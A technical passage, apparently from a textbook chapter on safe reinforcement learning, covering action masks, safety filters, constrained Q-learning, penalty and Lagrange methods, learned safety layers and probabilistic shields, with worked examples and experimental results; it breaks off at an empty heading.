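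Feasible sets made of separate pieces need more care. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle by steering between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. Projection turns a proposal of −0.1 into −0.5 and a proposal of 0.1 into 0.5, so a tiny change in the policy can send the car to the other side. Random replacement may pick the left at one step and the right at the next. A ray or generator mask can use only one of the two pieces, which at least keeps the car on one side. A truncated distribution can cover both, but the state then has to record which side the car is taking. Braking is a valid fallback if the car still has room to stop, although the car will make little progress until its policy learns to steer around the obstacle.

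## Enforcing constraints during learning or only afterwards

A designer can use a mask or safety filter throughout training or add it to a finished policy. Either way, the machine executes only allowed actions, but it may earn much less reward if the constraint is added only after training. Kalweit and colleagues prove this with a small decision tree, which could represent a parts cart's routes through a warehouse. The cart can enter aisle A or aisle B. Aisle B leads to a delivery that earns a reward of 2. Aisle A leads to a fork, where a shortcut through a forbidden area earns 3 and a permitted detour earns 1. The other steps earn nothing, and there is no discounting.

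Ordinary Q-learning repeats this update:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,b) ], with the maximum over all actions b

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new one. *Constrained Q-learning* changes only the maximum, which now covers the feasible action set of the next state:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,b) ], with the maximum over b in S(s′)

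After enough updates, the two methods arrive at these values:

| | Ordinary update | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, at the fork | 3 | Ignored |
| Detour, at the fork | 1 | 1 |
| Aisle A, at the entrance | 3 | 1 |
| Aisle B, at the entrance | 2 | 2 |
| Reward with a mask at execution | 1 | 2 |

Without a mask, a cart that follows the ordinary values crosses the forbidden area and earns a reward of 3. A mask applied only at execution keeps the cart out of that area. Both aisles are allowed at the entrance, however, so the cart still enters aisle A, and at the fork it can only take the detour. It earns 1 instead of 2, because the value of aisle A included a reward that the mask prevents it from collecting.

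Further training with the constrained update would soon correct this. With α = 0.5, each visit to aisle A moves its value halfway towards 1, from 3 to 2 and then to 1.5, which is below the value of aisle B.

### Experiments with trees and lane changes

In 2020, Kalweit and colleagues tested constrained Q-learning on larger trees with one to ten tempting but unsafe branches. They compared it with Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples to find the best safe path with one branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten. Part of this advantage arose because the constrained learner could check which actions were unsafe, while the other learner had to try them. The trees also suit the method, since every path that has a higher reward than the best safe one is unsafe.

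Their main study used the motorway car, with its rules on safety, keeping right and comfort. They trained neural networks on 500,000 transitions from a car choosing random actions in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They ran the training ten times for each method and tested in traffic with 20 to 80 vehicles.

| Method | Treatment of the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Q-learning | In every update and at execution | Kept all the rules at every step and drove fast |
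| Mask at execution only | Only when the car chooses an action | Never changed lane in any run |
| Penalties in the reward | A charge for lane changes and for driving further left | Fast with many violations, or slow with few |
| Penalties in the training loss | A charge on the Q-values of actions that break a rule | Fast with many violations, or slow with few |

The comfort rule's limit on predicted lane changes may explain why the car that used a mask only at execution never changed lane. Ordinary training doesn't discourage frequent lane changes, so the predicted count may always have exceeded the limit.

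The comparison with penalties is less decisive. Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each penalty method, but the reward penalty did not match the keep-right rule because it lowered the car's reward in any lane except the rightmost, even while overtaking. A penalty that followed the rule more closely might have produced fewer violations at the same speed.

They also trained the car on HighD, a set of aerial recordings of German motorways. From 147 hours of recordings, they extracted about 20,000 transitions with 5,000 lane changes by human drivers. In simulated traffic with 20 to 40 vehicles, this car did as well as the one trained in the simulator, but it did worse with 50 or more. Constrained Q-learning can therefore learn from existing recordings, as long as a program can check the rules in each recorded state. They tested the car only in the simulator, so the results provide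 little evidence of how it would drive on a real road.

### Training and deploying with the same filter

Oh and colleagues leave the learning algorithm unchanged and put a filter between the agent and the world. A *perfect filter* φ always executes a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe. In the resulting *filtered MDP*, proposing action a has the reward and transition probabilities of the action that the filter executes:

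r_φ(s,a) = r(s, φ(s,a)) and P_φ(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s, φ(s,a))

Their theorem has three parts. The system never leaves the viability kernel during training, whatever actions the agent proposes. An algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges in the filtered one. If a policy's value is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP, then using that policy with the filter achieves a value within ε of that of the best policy that is always safe.

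The proof of the last claim compares two equations. In the filtered MDP, the best value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The filter φ leaves every safe action unchanged and never outputs an unsafe one, so as a ranges over all actions, φ(s,a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over the safe action set, which gives the equation for the best safe policy. This equation has only one solution, because applying it to two different guesses for V makes the largest difference between them at most γ times as large. The best value with the filter therefore equals the best value of any safe policy.

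In the warehouse, whether the cart proposes the shortcut or the detour, it takes the detour and earns 1. Aisle A is therefore worth 1, and the cart learns to take aisle B, as it does with constrained Q-learning. This is consistent with the counterexample of Kalweit and colleagues, where the agent trained without a filter and used one only at execution.

The filter must stay in place after training. At the fork, both proposals earn the same reward, so the agent may never learn to stop proposing the shortcut. Without the filter, the cart could drive into the forbidden area.

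According to Oh and colleagues, many researchers wrongly believed that filtering hinders learning and limits the final reward. But whether safety reduces performance depends on what is being compared. The best unrestricted route earns 3 and the best safe one earns 2, so the safety rule lowers the reward by 1 whatever the training method. Adding the filter only after training lowers it by another 1, and the theorem shows how to avoid this second loss.

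### When the premises fail

The theorem rests on several premises, apart from technical conditions on the state and action spaces:

| Premise | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The kernel is not empty, and the filter uses exactly this set | A set that is too large allows failures, and one that is too small costs reward |
| Every training run starts in the kernel | No action is certain to prevent a failure |
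| The transition probabilities and rewards stay the same | The filter may pass actions that are no longer safe |
| The filter stays the same | The agent has to learn in an environment that keeps changing |
| Rewards are bounded and γ is below 1 | The best value may be infinite |
| The learning algorithm would converge without a filter | Training is still safe but may not find the best policy |

The transition probabilities are hard to keep fixed on a real machine. As the brakes wear, the cart needs more room to stop, and a filter that still uses the old stopping distance can let it drive too far. People may also change their behaviour, for example by walking closer to a robot once they have seen that it always stops.

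If the filter's set is smaller than the kernel but still controlled invariant, the same proof works with that set instead. The agent then matches the best policy that stays inside the smaller set. In the warehouse, a filter that needlessly closed aisle B would cap the reward at 1, however long the agent trained.

Convergence is also a strong assumption, because the standard proofs cover tables of values and a few other simple cases, while most robots use neural networks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to filter the actions of such learners. The filter can act as part of the environment, or it can be built into the policy so that the learning algorithm calculates gradients through it. The best achievable value is the same for both. For stochastic policies trained with certain common estimates of how good each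 action was, the updates are also identical.

Deterministic policies are harder to train because projection can remove the learning signal. In a quadrotor example with the filter in the environment, the policy still proposed actions outside the safe set after 50 updates because the estimated value was flat in the direction of that set. When the filter is inside the policy, the problem arises in the gradient calculation instead, and Markgraf and colleagues found that this generally hinders learning more.

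A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a perfect filter, this does not lower the best achievable reward, because the best safe policy can propose actions that the filter leaves unchanged. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with a suitable remedy of this kind, the filter inside the policy could match or outperform the one in the environment.

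Filtering can also speed up learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a study of a drifting car, training with a filter converged faster and earned more reward. The filter made large corrections early on and fewer as the policy improved. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment for competitive robot games, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

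### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall.

They compared two filters that both use a learned fallback policy. The *value-based filter* uses a neural network to estimate whether a proposed action is safe, and switches to the fallback if it isn't. The *rollout-based filter* simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action only if the simulated car comes almost to a stop without a violation. A stationary car stays safe in these tasks, so the fallback can always bring the car to safety after an accepted action if the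 simulation is accurate.

The baselines were CPO, which uses an expected-cost budget, and unfiltered SAC, where each violation ended the episode. SAC also trained the filtered policies. Each method had five runs, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | Similar to SAC | Highest |
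| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Similar to SAC | Similar to SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Most on Circle | Good | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal | Much lower, but equal after longer training | Very low, then similar to SAC after longer training |

The rollout-based filter beat unfiltered SAC on Circle, which the theorem does not explain. A filter can only remove options, so unfiltered SAC must have failed to find the best policy available to it. High speed near the wall often ends in a violation, so the filter probably helped by leaving more of the training time for useful driving. On Goal the car often has a clear path, and the filter made less difference.

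The count of zero violations does not cover building the filter. The fallback policy took two million training steps, about 20 times the training budget for Goal. That much training is reasonable in a simulator, especially if several tasks can share the filter, but a physical robot could not safely learn its fallback policy in the same way.

### What an over-cautious filter costs

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem with a neural network as the filter. One test shows how the choice of filter limits the reward. A moving point must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward increases as it approaches points 2 units away, so the best safe policy stays close to the 1-unit limit. The table gives results for policies trained with four different filters; returns closer to zero are better.

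| Filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier function | −219.4 | 100% |
| Learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Simplified barrier, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simplified barrier, permissive setting | −187.5 | 0% |

The simplified barrier ignores the limit on acceleration. As a result, its cautious setting makes the point slow down too early in some states, which lowers the return by 22 points, and its permissive setting lets the point leave the safe region every time. The learned filter's return is within about 1 point of the exact filter's.

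Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison between early and late filtering. On a version of the Circle task, the policy trained with the filter earned a return of 19.2 and had no violations. A policy trained without the filter earned 9.0 when the filter was added afterwards, and 1.6% of its runs were unsafe. The filter was trained on the same runs as the policy, so the unfiltered policy's many unsafe proposals may have made the filter harder to train. A new policy trained with a finished filter earned 18.5, which supports the idea of building a filter once and reusing it.

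On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, the learned filter kept all but about two of 4,096 walks (99.95%) clear of protected areas and retained 97% of the unfiltered return. A simplified barrier reached the same safety rate but retained only 86% or 90% of the return, depending on its setting. The barrier's caution only partly explains its lower return, because Zhang and colleagues added it to a finished walking policy instead of training with it.

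The same filter has a partial answer for unsafe starts. Its training loss adds the size of the correction to a heavily weighted term for predicted harm:

‖executed action − proposed action‖² + λ max(0, predicted harm + margin)

When every action has predicted harm above zero, the loss still favours the least harmful one, so the filter always has an output. In tests where someone pushed the humanoid near a protected area, it often let itself fall away from the area. It stayed clear in 85.5% of runs, barely more than the 84.5% for the best barrier, and its return was about 30% lower. Falling did not count as unsafe, so the result supports the filter only where protecting the person matters more than staying upright.

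### Is a large penalty enough?

A simpler approach leaves every action available and subtracts a penalty p from the reward for each failure. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that a finite penalty can be enough. For any p above some threshold, every optimal policy for the penalised reward is also an optimal safe policy.

In the warehouse, a penalty p for entering the forbidden area reduces the value of the shortcut to 3 − p. With p = 1.5, a cart at the entrance takes aisle B, but a cart that starts at the fork still takes the shortcut, because the shortcut is worth 1.5 and the alternative is worth 1. With p above 2, the cart avoids the forbidden area from both starting points and earns the same rewards as under the constrained update.

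The proof makes these assumptions:

- Each action has a single, certain outcome.
- Rewards are bounded, and the system starts in the viability kernel.
- A system that leaves the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps T.
- The agent finds an exactly optimal policy.

The delay matters because discounting shrinks a late penalty. Suppose the cart collects the 3 immediately but crashes T steps later. The detour is better only if 3 − γᵀp < 1, so p must exceed 2/γᵀ. With T = 20, this threshold is about 16 for γ = 0.9 but nearly 55,000 for γ = 0.6. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise applying the penalty as early as possible, ideally when failure first becomes unavoidable.

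The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In their example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it receives a reward of 1 only for settling at its target, any positive penalty is enough. If it receives that reward whenever it is near the target height, at any speed, the penalty must be about 111, because the satellite can also collect reward on the way to a crash.

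When an action only sometimes causes a collision, the penalty needed to deter it can grow without limit as the collision becomes less likely. In the earlier example, a cart earns 10 on a fast route and 6 on a slow one. If the fast route has a collision probability of 0.05, the slow route is better only when 0.05p exceeds 4, so the penalty p must be above 80. If the probability is 0.0001, the penalty must be above 40,000. A designer who does not know the probability cannot be sure that any given penalty is large enough, but a filter that forbids every possible collision does not depend on that probability.

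A fixed penalty also cannot reliably enforce a budget above zero. With a collision probability of 0.05, the cart always drives fast if the penalty is just below 80 and always drives slowly if it is just above 80. At exactly 80, every mixture of the two scores 6, including the mixture with 20% fast driving that a budget of 0.01 requires and the policy of always driving fast, which exceeds it. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that even the correct penalty can lead to a policy that breaks the budget.

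### Lagrange multipliers

Many algorithms adjust the penalty during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this approach as often the most practical way to train policies under a cost budget. The penalty weight is a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which rises when the expected cost C is over the budget d and falls when it is under:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η(C − d) }

Here η is a step size. Suppose η is 100, λ starts at 0.5, the budget is zero, and the cart always takes the better route for the current λ. Each update on the fast route adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 to λ. After 16 updates λ is 80.5 and the cart switches to the slow route, where C is zero, so λ stops changing.

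With a budget of 0.01, λ never converges. Each update on the fast route adds 4 and each update on the slow route subtracts 1. Once λ is near 80, it repeats the cycle 79.5, 83.5, 82.5, 81.5, 80.5, and the cart takes the fast route in one update out of five. This is exactly the 20% average that the budget allows, but the policy at each update is either five times over the budget or needlessly slow.

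A zero budget avoids this cycle because costs are never negative, so λ can never fall. But if every policy has some risk of failure, perhaps because a few training runs start outside the kernel, C never reaches zero, so λ keeps rising and the reward counts for less and less compared with the penalty. In exact calculations this may not change what the cart does from safe states, but very large penalties can make neural networks hard to train.

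*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single multiplier pools the risk over all states and cannot guarantee that any particular state is safe. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) instead use a second neural network to learn a multiplier for each state. In their theory, the multiplier is zero where the policy is safely under the limit, is positive but finite where the limit restricts the policy, and tends to infinity where no policy can meet the limit. Very large values can therefore help the designer identify states where the limit cannot be met.

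This distinction is weaker with a zero budget. Every safe state then has a cost of zero, which is also its limit, so a small or moderate multiplier no longer shows how close the state is to the boundary. Separate multipliers can also make the oscillations larger, because each update to the network affects the multipliers of many states at once.

### Penalties and random exploration

Some popular algorithms, including SAC, reward randomness by adding a bonus equal to the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a *temperature* τ. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), so even a heavily penalised action has a nonzero probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, but that a large enough one can make the probability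 of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes.

At the warehouse fork, the penalised shortcut is worth 3 − p and the detour is worth 1. If we ignore any bonus collected later, the shortcut has a probability of

1 / (1 + e^((p − 2)/τ))

With τ = 1, this is 4.7% for a penalty of 5 and 0.03% for a penalty of 10. Raising τ to 4 increases the second figure to 12%, so the penalty has to increase with the temperature. After training, engineers often execute only the most likely action, which is safe once the penalty is above a finite threshold.

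Randomness during training can also make this final policy more robust. A robot beside a cliff has fewer safe actions than one in the open, so it can earn less entropy bonus there. With four safe actions the bonus can reach ln 4 = 1.39 times the temperature, and with three only ln 3 = 1.10 times. The robot therefore tends to keep its distance from the cliff. In Massiani and colleagues' simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood larger random disturbances to their actions, although training had included none. However, the hopper moved more slowly at higher temperatures, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

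### Failures before the policy is safe

The results on penalties describe the policy at the end of training. During training, the agent usually learns that an action is dangerous by trying it. In the zero-budget example, the cart stopped taking the fast route only after 16 updates to the multiplier. If each update used 100 trips to estimate the expected cost, the cart would make 1,600 fast trips and have about 80 collisions. A larger starting penalty would reduce the number of collisions, but the cart would still have to collide at least once before it experienced any penalty.

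When a neural network represents the values, an update for one state also changes the values of others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case. Experimental results are mixed. *Safe Value Functions* cites a benchmark in which penalty methods met the limits and outperformed CPO, but on the Circle task of Zhang and colleagues, every penalty and multiplier method had some violations. The Circle comparison used only three training runs per method, so it is better evidence that these methods can fail than of how often they do.

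Penalties are still useful in a simulator, where collisions do no damage and the designer may not have a formula for the safe set. They can also prepare a policy for a filter. In the warehouse, a cart trained with a penalty above 2 already takes aisle B, so adding an exact filter afterwards does not worsen its performance. This works only if the penalty and the filter follow the same rule. If the simulator penalises contact with people but the real robot's filter requires a clearance of 1 m, the policy may plan a route through a gap that the filter blocks, and the robot then has to turn back, as the cart did at the fork.

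## Constraint signals that are uncertain or learned

Masks and filters need a test that identifies the safe actions, and so far that test has mostly been correct. On a real robot, it may depend on a model trained on data, on estimated probabilities or on recordings of what people do. A designer then has to distinguish three sets of actions in each state:

- The *truly safe set* is the safe action set for the machine's real behaviour. Usually nobody knows it exactly.
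- The *verified set* contains the actions that a proof or an exhaustive check shows to be safe under stated assumptions. If the assumptions hold, every action in it is truly safe.
- The *predicted set* contains the actions that a learned model labels as safe. It can be too large, too small or both.

The cart from the earlier example drives at 2 m/s towards a wall 6 m away, must stay at least 1 m from it and makes one decision per second. The last row is invented.

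| Set | Accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Truly safe | −1 to 0.33 |
| Verified with the barrier function | −1 to 0.2 |
| Predicted by a learned model | −0.9 to 0.5 |

The learned model allows accelerations between 0.33 and 0.5, after which the cart cannot stop before the 1 m line. Such errors may explain the violations under Oh and colleagues' value-based filter. The model also forbids full braking. This does no harm in the present state, because gentler braking is also safe. But if the cart accelerates at 0.33, full braking is its only safe action a second later, and forbidding it creates an empty state.

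### A learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained neural networks to predict how an action changes each constraint signal. They used the same linear approximation as Brahmanage and colleagues, in which the next score is c(s) + g(s)·a and a network calculates g(s) from the state. If the threshold is C and the policy proposes a, their *safety layer* executes a − λg, where

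λ = max{ 0, (c(s) + g·a − C) / (g·g) }

This is the nearest action that meets the predicted limit. For the earlier cart, which is 1.4 m from a person and must stay at least 1 m away, c(s) is −0.4, C is 0 and g is 0.5. If the policy proposes 1.2 m/s, λ is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 and the cart drives at 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 m/s, which brings it to exactly 1 m from the person. If the network has learned a g of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the cart drives at 1 m/s and ends up 0.9 m from the person.

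The formula assumes that an allowed action exists and that at most one limit matters at a time. With several limits, the layer corrects only for the one with the largest λ. Suppose a drone may fly east at no more than 0.2 m/s and north at no more than 0.3 m/s, and its policy proposes 1 m/s in both directions. The layer cuts the eastward speed to 0.2 m/s but leaves the northward speed at 1 m/s. Dalal and colleagues considered the single-limit assumption reasonable for obstacles because usually only one is closest.

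The layer was tested in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a walled region. None of the ten training runs per task had a violation with the layer, whereas training with penalties for approaching the walls produced many. The layer started correcting actions some distance from the walls, which left the ball or spaceship room to slow down. The violation count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the training data, which ended whenever the ball or spaceship broke a limit.

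When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the constraint signals more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well. A likely reason is that safety depends on accurate predictions for actions near the limit, and an average over the whole data set can hide errors there.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody has written the rule down, but people follow it. Scobee and Sastry infer such rules by comparing what people do with what they would do if nothing were forbidden. They assume that the reward R is known, that outcomes are certain and that people choose a route ξ with a probability proportional to e^(R(ξ)). The probability of N demonstrations under a set of constraints K is then

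P(demonstrations | K) = Π e^(R(ξ)) / Z(K)^N

Here Z(K) is the sum of e^(R(ξ)) over all routes K allows. The rewards of the demonstrated routes are fixed, so the best constraint removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration.

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of drivers will use aisle A, 30% will use B and 10% will use C, but all ten demonstrations use B. Forbidding A makes each demonstration 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together about 9,500 times as likely. Forbidding C as well makes the ten demonstrations another 18 times as likely. But C may be allowed, because even if drivers could choose between B and C, there is a 5.6% chance that all ten would use B. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit too little.

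The method can miss real restrictions and infer false ones. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, it found the obstacle but missed parts of it, and it added three restrictions where the floor was clear. In a simulated grid, it missed a forbidden diagonal move because that move would have been rare even if it were allowed, though a robot with a different task might make it. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule, so a single careless trip through aisle A would prevent it from learning that A is closed.

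A learned constraint may also cover more than the failures themselves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies it as the set of states from which a system cannot avoid failure. In the braking example, careful drivers avoid being 2 units from the wall at speed 3, even though a car in that state has not yet hit anything. The constraint therefore depends on the demonstrators' brakes. A vehicle with weaker brakes needs more room, so the same constraint would let it drive into states from which it cannot stop in time.

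### Risk per step and risk per run

If disturbances have a known bound, a filter can check every possible next state. For example, if a slippery floor adds at most 0.1 m to the stopping distance, an extra 0.1 m of clearance is enough. To account for people, the filter needs a similar bound on how fast they can move. If the noise has no bound, a rule that allows zero risk may leave no feasible action, so the designer has to tolerate some probability δ of a violation at each step.

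A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If δ is 0.0001 and the steps are independent, the chance of an hour without a violation is

0.9999^36,000 ≈ 0.027

The robot therefore breaks the rule in about 97% of hours. The designer can derive δ from an hourly limit using the *union bound*, which states that the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities. To meet an hourly limit of 1%, the designer can set δ to 0.01/36,000, or about 0.00000028.

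The union bound holds even if the steps are not independent, but it can be much too strict when violations occur at many steps in a row, as when a robot falls and stays on the floor.

No fixed positive risk per step is small enough for a machine that runs forever. If every step has a risk of at least p, the chance of surviving n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero. A designer has to limit the period or let the permitted risk shrink. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give step t its own budget, such as

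ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

The per-step risk budgets add up to ε over an infinite run. With ε = 0.01, the budget is 0.006 at the first step but only about 5 × 10⁻¹² after an hour at ten steps a second, so a robot that cannot avoid a small constant risk at each step will soon exceed its budget.

### Probabilistic shields

A *probabilistic shield* allows an action only if the estimated risk of a later violation is below a threshold. Goodall and Belardinelli estimate this risk by assuming that a backup policy, meant to avoid violations, takes over after the proposed action. If the risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

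Dividing the budget evenly between the steps is too conservative here, because each check already includes the risk of all later steps. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore subtract only the immediate risk and divide the rest by the probability that the step is safe. If the budget is 1% and an action has an immediate risk of 0.4%, the remaining budget is (0.01 − 0.004)/(1 − 0.004), or about 0.6%.

With exact transition probabilities, the shield came close to or exceeded the required safety level in four small simulated tasks. The lowest result was 95.1% safe runs (± 0.9 points), where the requirement was 96%. When the probabilities are estimated, the number of visits that the proof requires for each state–action pair grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps the check looks ahead and ε′ is below the step's budget. For 400 states, H = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, this is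 40 billion visits, even without the remaining factors in the formula, so the guarantee for estimated probabilities is mainly theoretical.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Its method estimates a range for each probability and updates the shield as data arrive. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a *robust* shield uses the upper end and forbids the action, while an *optimistic* one uses the lower end and allows it.

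With little data, the robust shield classified nearly every action as unsafe, so it often left the agent with no allowed actions. In those states, the shield instead allowed any action whose estimated safety was within one percentage point of the best action's. This kept the agent moving but did not enforce the safety threshold. The agent also ignored the shield in 5% of its training steps, because otherwise it might never have learned that some forbidden actions were safe.

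Caution did not always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, the robust shield kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route because less familiar routes had wider ranges and looked worse. The shield also does not track the risk that the agent has already taken, so it applies its 5% threshold separately in each state. With the default settings, 8.3% of the aircraft's episodes were unsafe.

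The lookahead mattered even more. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In the gravity task, it must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing.

| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
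| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A shield with a 75-step lookahead did nothing to keep the agent off the risky road. A 100-step lookahead removed the danger completely, but a designer who does not know the length of the road cannot tell how many steps are enough.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a required probability of safety throughout learning, but only if the designer knows the safety-relevant transition probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not require the designer to know them. It adds a risk budget to the state and trains a *cost critic*, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected cost after each action. If the policy's choices would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

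At the fork from the first example, with a budget of 0.01, a shield with an accurate critic allows the fast route on 20% of trips, the same share as under the ordinary expected-cost budget. If the critic estimates the fast route's cost at 0.02 instead of 0.05, the shield allows it on 50% of trips, and the true expected cost is 0.025, or 2.5 times the budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the possible excess is 20, while the cost limit was 10 in four of their six simulated tasks. Measured costs were much lower than this worst case. They stayed under the limit throughout training in two tasks and after early training in two others, although each result comes from only three training runs. The proof that the shield still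 permits the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

### Learning how the machine moves

Another approach is to learn a model of the machine and work out the safe actions from it. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train several networks to predict the next state and treat the model as unreliable where the predictions disagree. They then train a filter inside the model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. As the robot collects more data, the reliable region grows and the filter can allow more actions.

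Eisele and colleagues assume unbounded noise, so they aim for a finite-horizon viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Their discount factor γ sets the average horizon to 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.99, this is 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second.

The filter sets one linear limit on the action in each state. For an acceleration between −1 and 1, the network outputs a number u between −1 and 1. If u is negative, the limit is a ≤ 1 − 2|u|, so u = −0.4 allows accelerations up to 0.2 and u = −0.9 only up to −0.8. The limit always falls within the range of actions, so the set of allowed actions is never empty, even when every action is unsafe.

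In a simulated cart-and-pole task, the filter had at most one failure per training run. On that task and a simulated two-legged walker, it reduced failures at least a hundredfold compared with three other methods. The walker has 17 state variables, far too many for a grid. However, Eisele and colleagues had only limited success in expanding the reliable region for the walker, and they ran no tests on a physical robot.

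In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample many possible models of the machine and accept a policy only if its expected cost is below the limit by a margin in every model. The proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the true one. If each sample has a probability of 0.001 of being close enough, about 4,600 samples give a 99% chance that at least one is. Vignola and colleagues note that the required number can be large, but that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

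They also assume that at least one policy meets the limit by some margin under every model that fits the designer's prior knowledge. This ensures that the set of acceptable policies is not empty, but it does not ensure a safe action in every state, because the limit applies to a policy's average cost. In tests on a remote-controlled race car, the method started from a policy trained on recorded drives. It improved the reward and kept collision costs within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. The car tests used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

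### X-Safe on robot arms

The X-Safe system of Beaudin and colleagues checks for collisions in a simulator instead of learning a safety signal. At each step, it tests 1,024 random joint positions within reach. If too many collide, it cuts away part of the region and tries again, up to 12 times. A ray mask then shrinks the policy's action to fit the remaining polytope.

The guarantee concerns the polytope's volume. With a probability of at least 99.5%, no more than 2% of the volume should consist of colliding positions. For a sequence of n actions, the union bound allows a failure probability of n × 0.5%, or 4% for eight actions. The number of samples that the guarantee requires is

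M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ε τ²)

With the paper's settings of δ = 0.005, ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.5, the number of samples M must be at least 2,120, about twice the 1,024 used. At the same confidence, 1,024 samples support a limit of about 4.1% of the volume instead of 2%.

A limit on the volume that collides is also not a limit on the risk of the chosen action, unless the arm picks a position at random from the polytope, as Beaudin and colleagues assume. A policy that reaches for a can between other objects may keep choosing positions in the small part that collides. Beaudin and colleagues add checks around the intended movement, which helps, but their formula does not account for these checks.

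The system was tested in 200 simulated episodes in which a Franka Panda arm moved a can out of a cluttered bin. RAIL is an earlier safeguard that uses a simplified model of the arm.

| Method | Successful episodes | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

Beaudin and colleagues also give X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02% in their text. Either figure is far below 2%, but episodes averaged about 1,060 steps, so the arm still spent an average of between 0.2 and 0.4 steps per episode in collision, compared with 21 at a rate of 2%.

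When X-Safe cannot confirm a polytope in time, it moves the arm towards the middle of the best one it has found. This happened in about 4% of steps. Replacing this fallback with stopping reduced the success rate to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

On a physical xArm7, the policy without X-Safe hit a newly added obstacle or the table in all 25 runs and succeeded in 52%. With X-Safe, it had no collisions in 25 runs and succeeded in 44%.

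### What a stated probability covers

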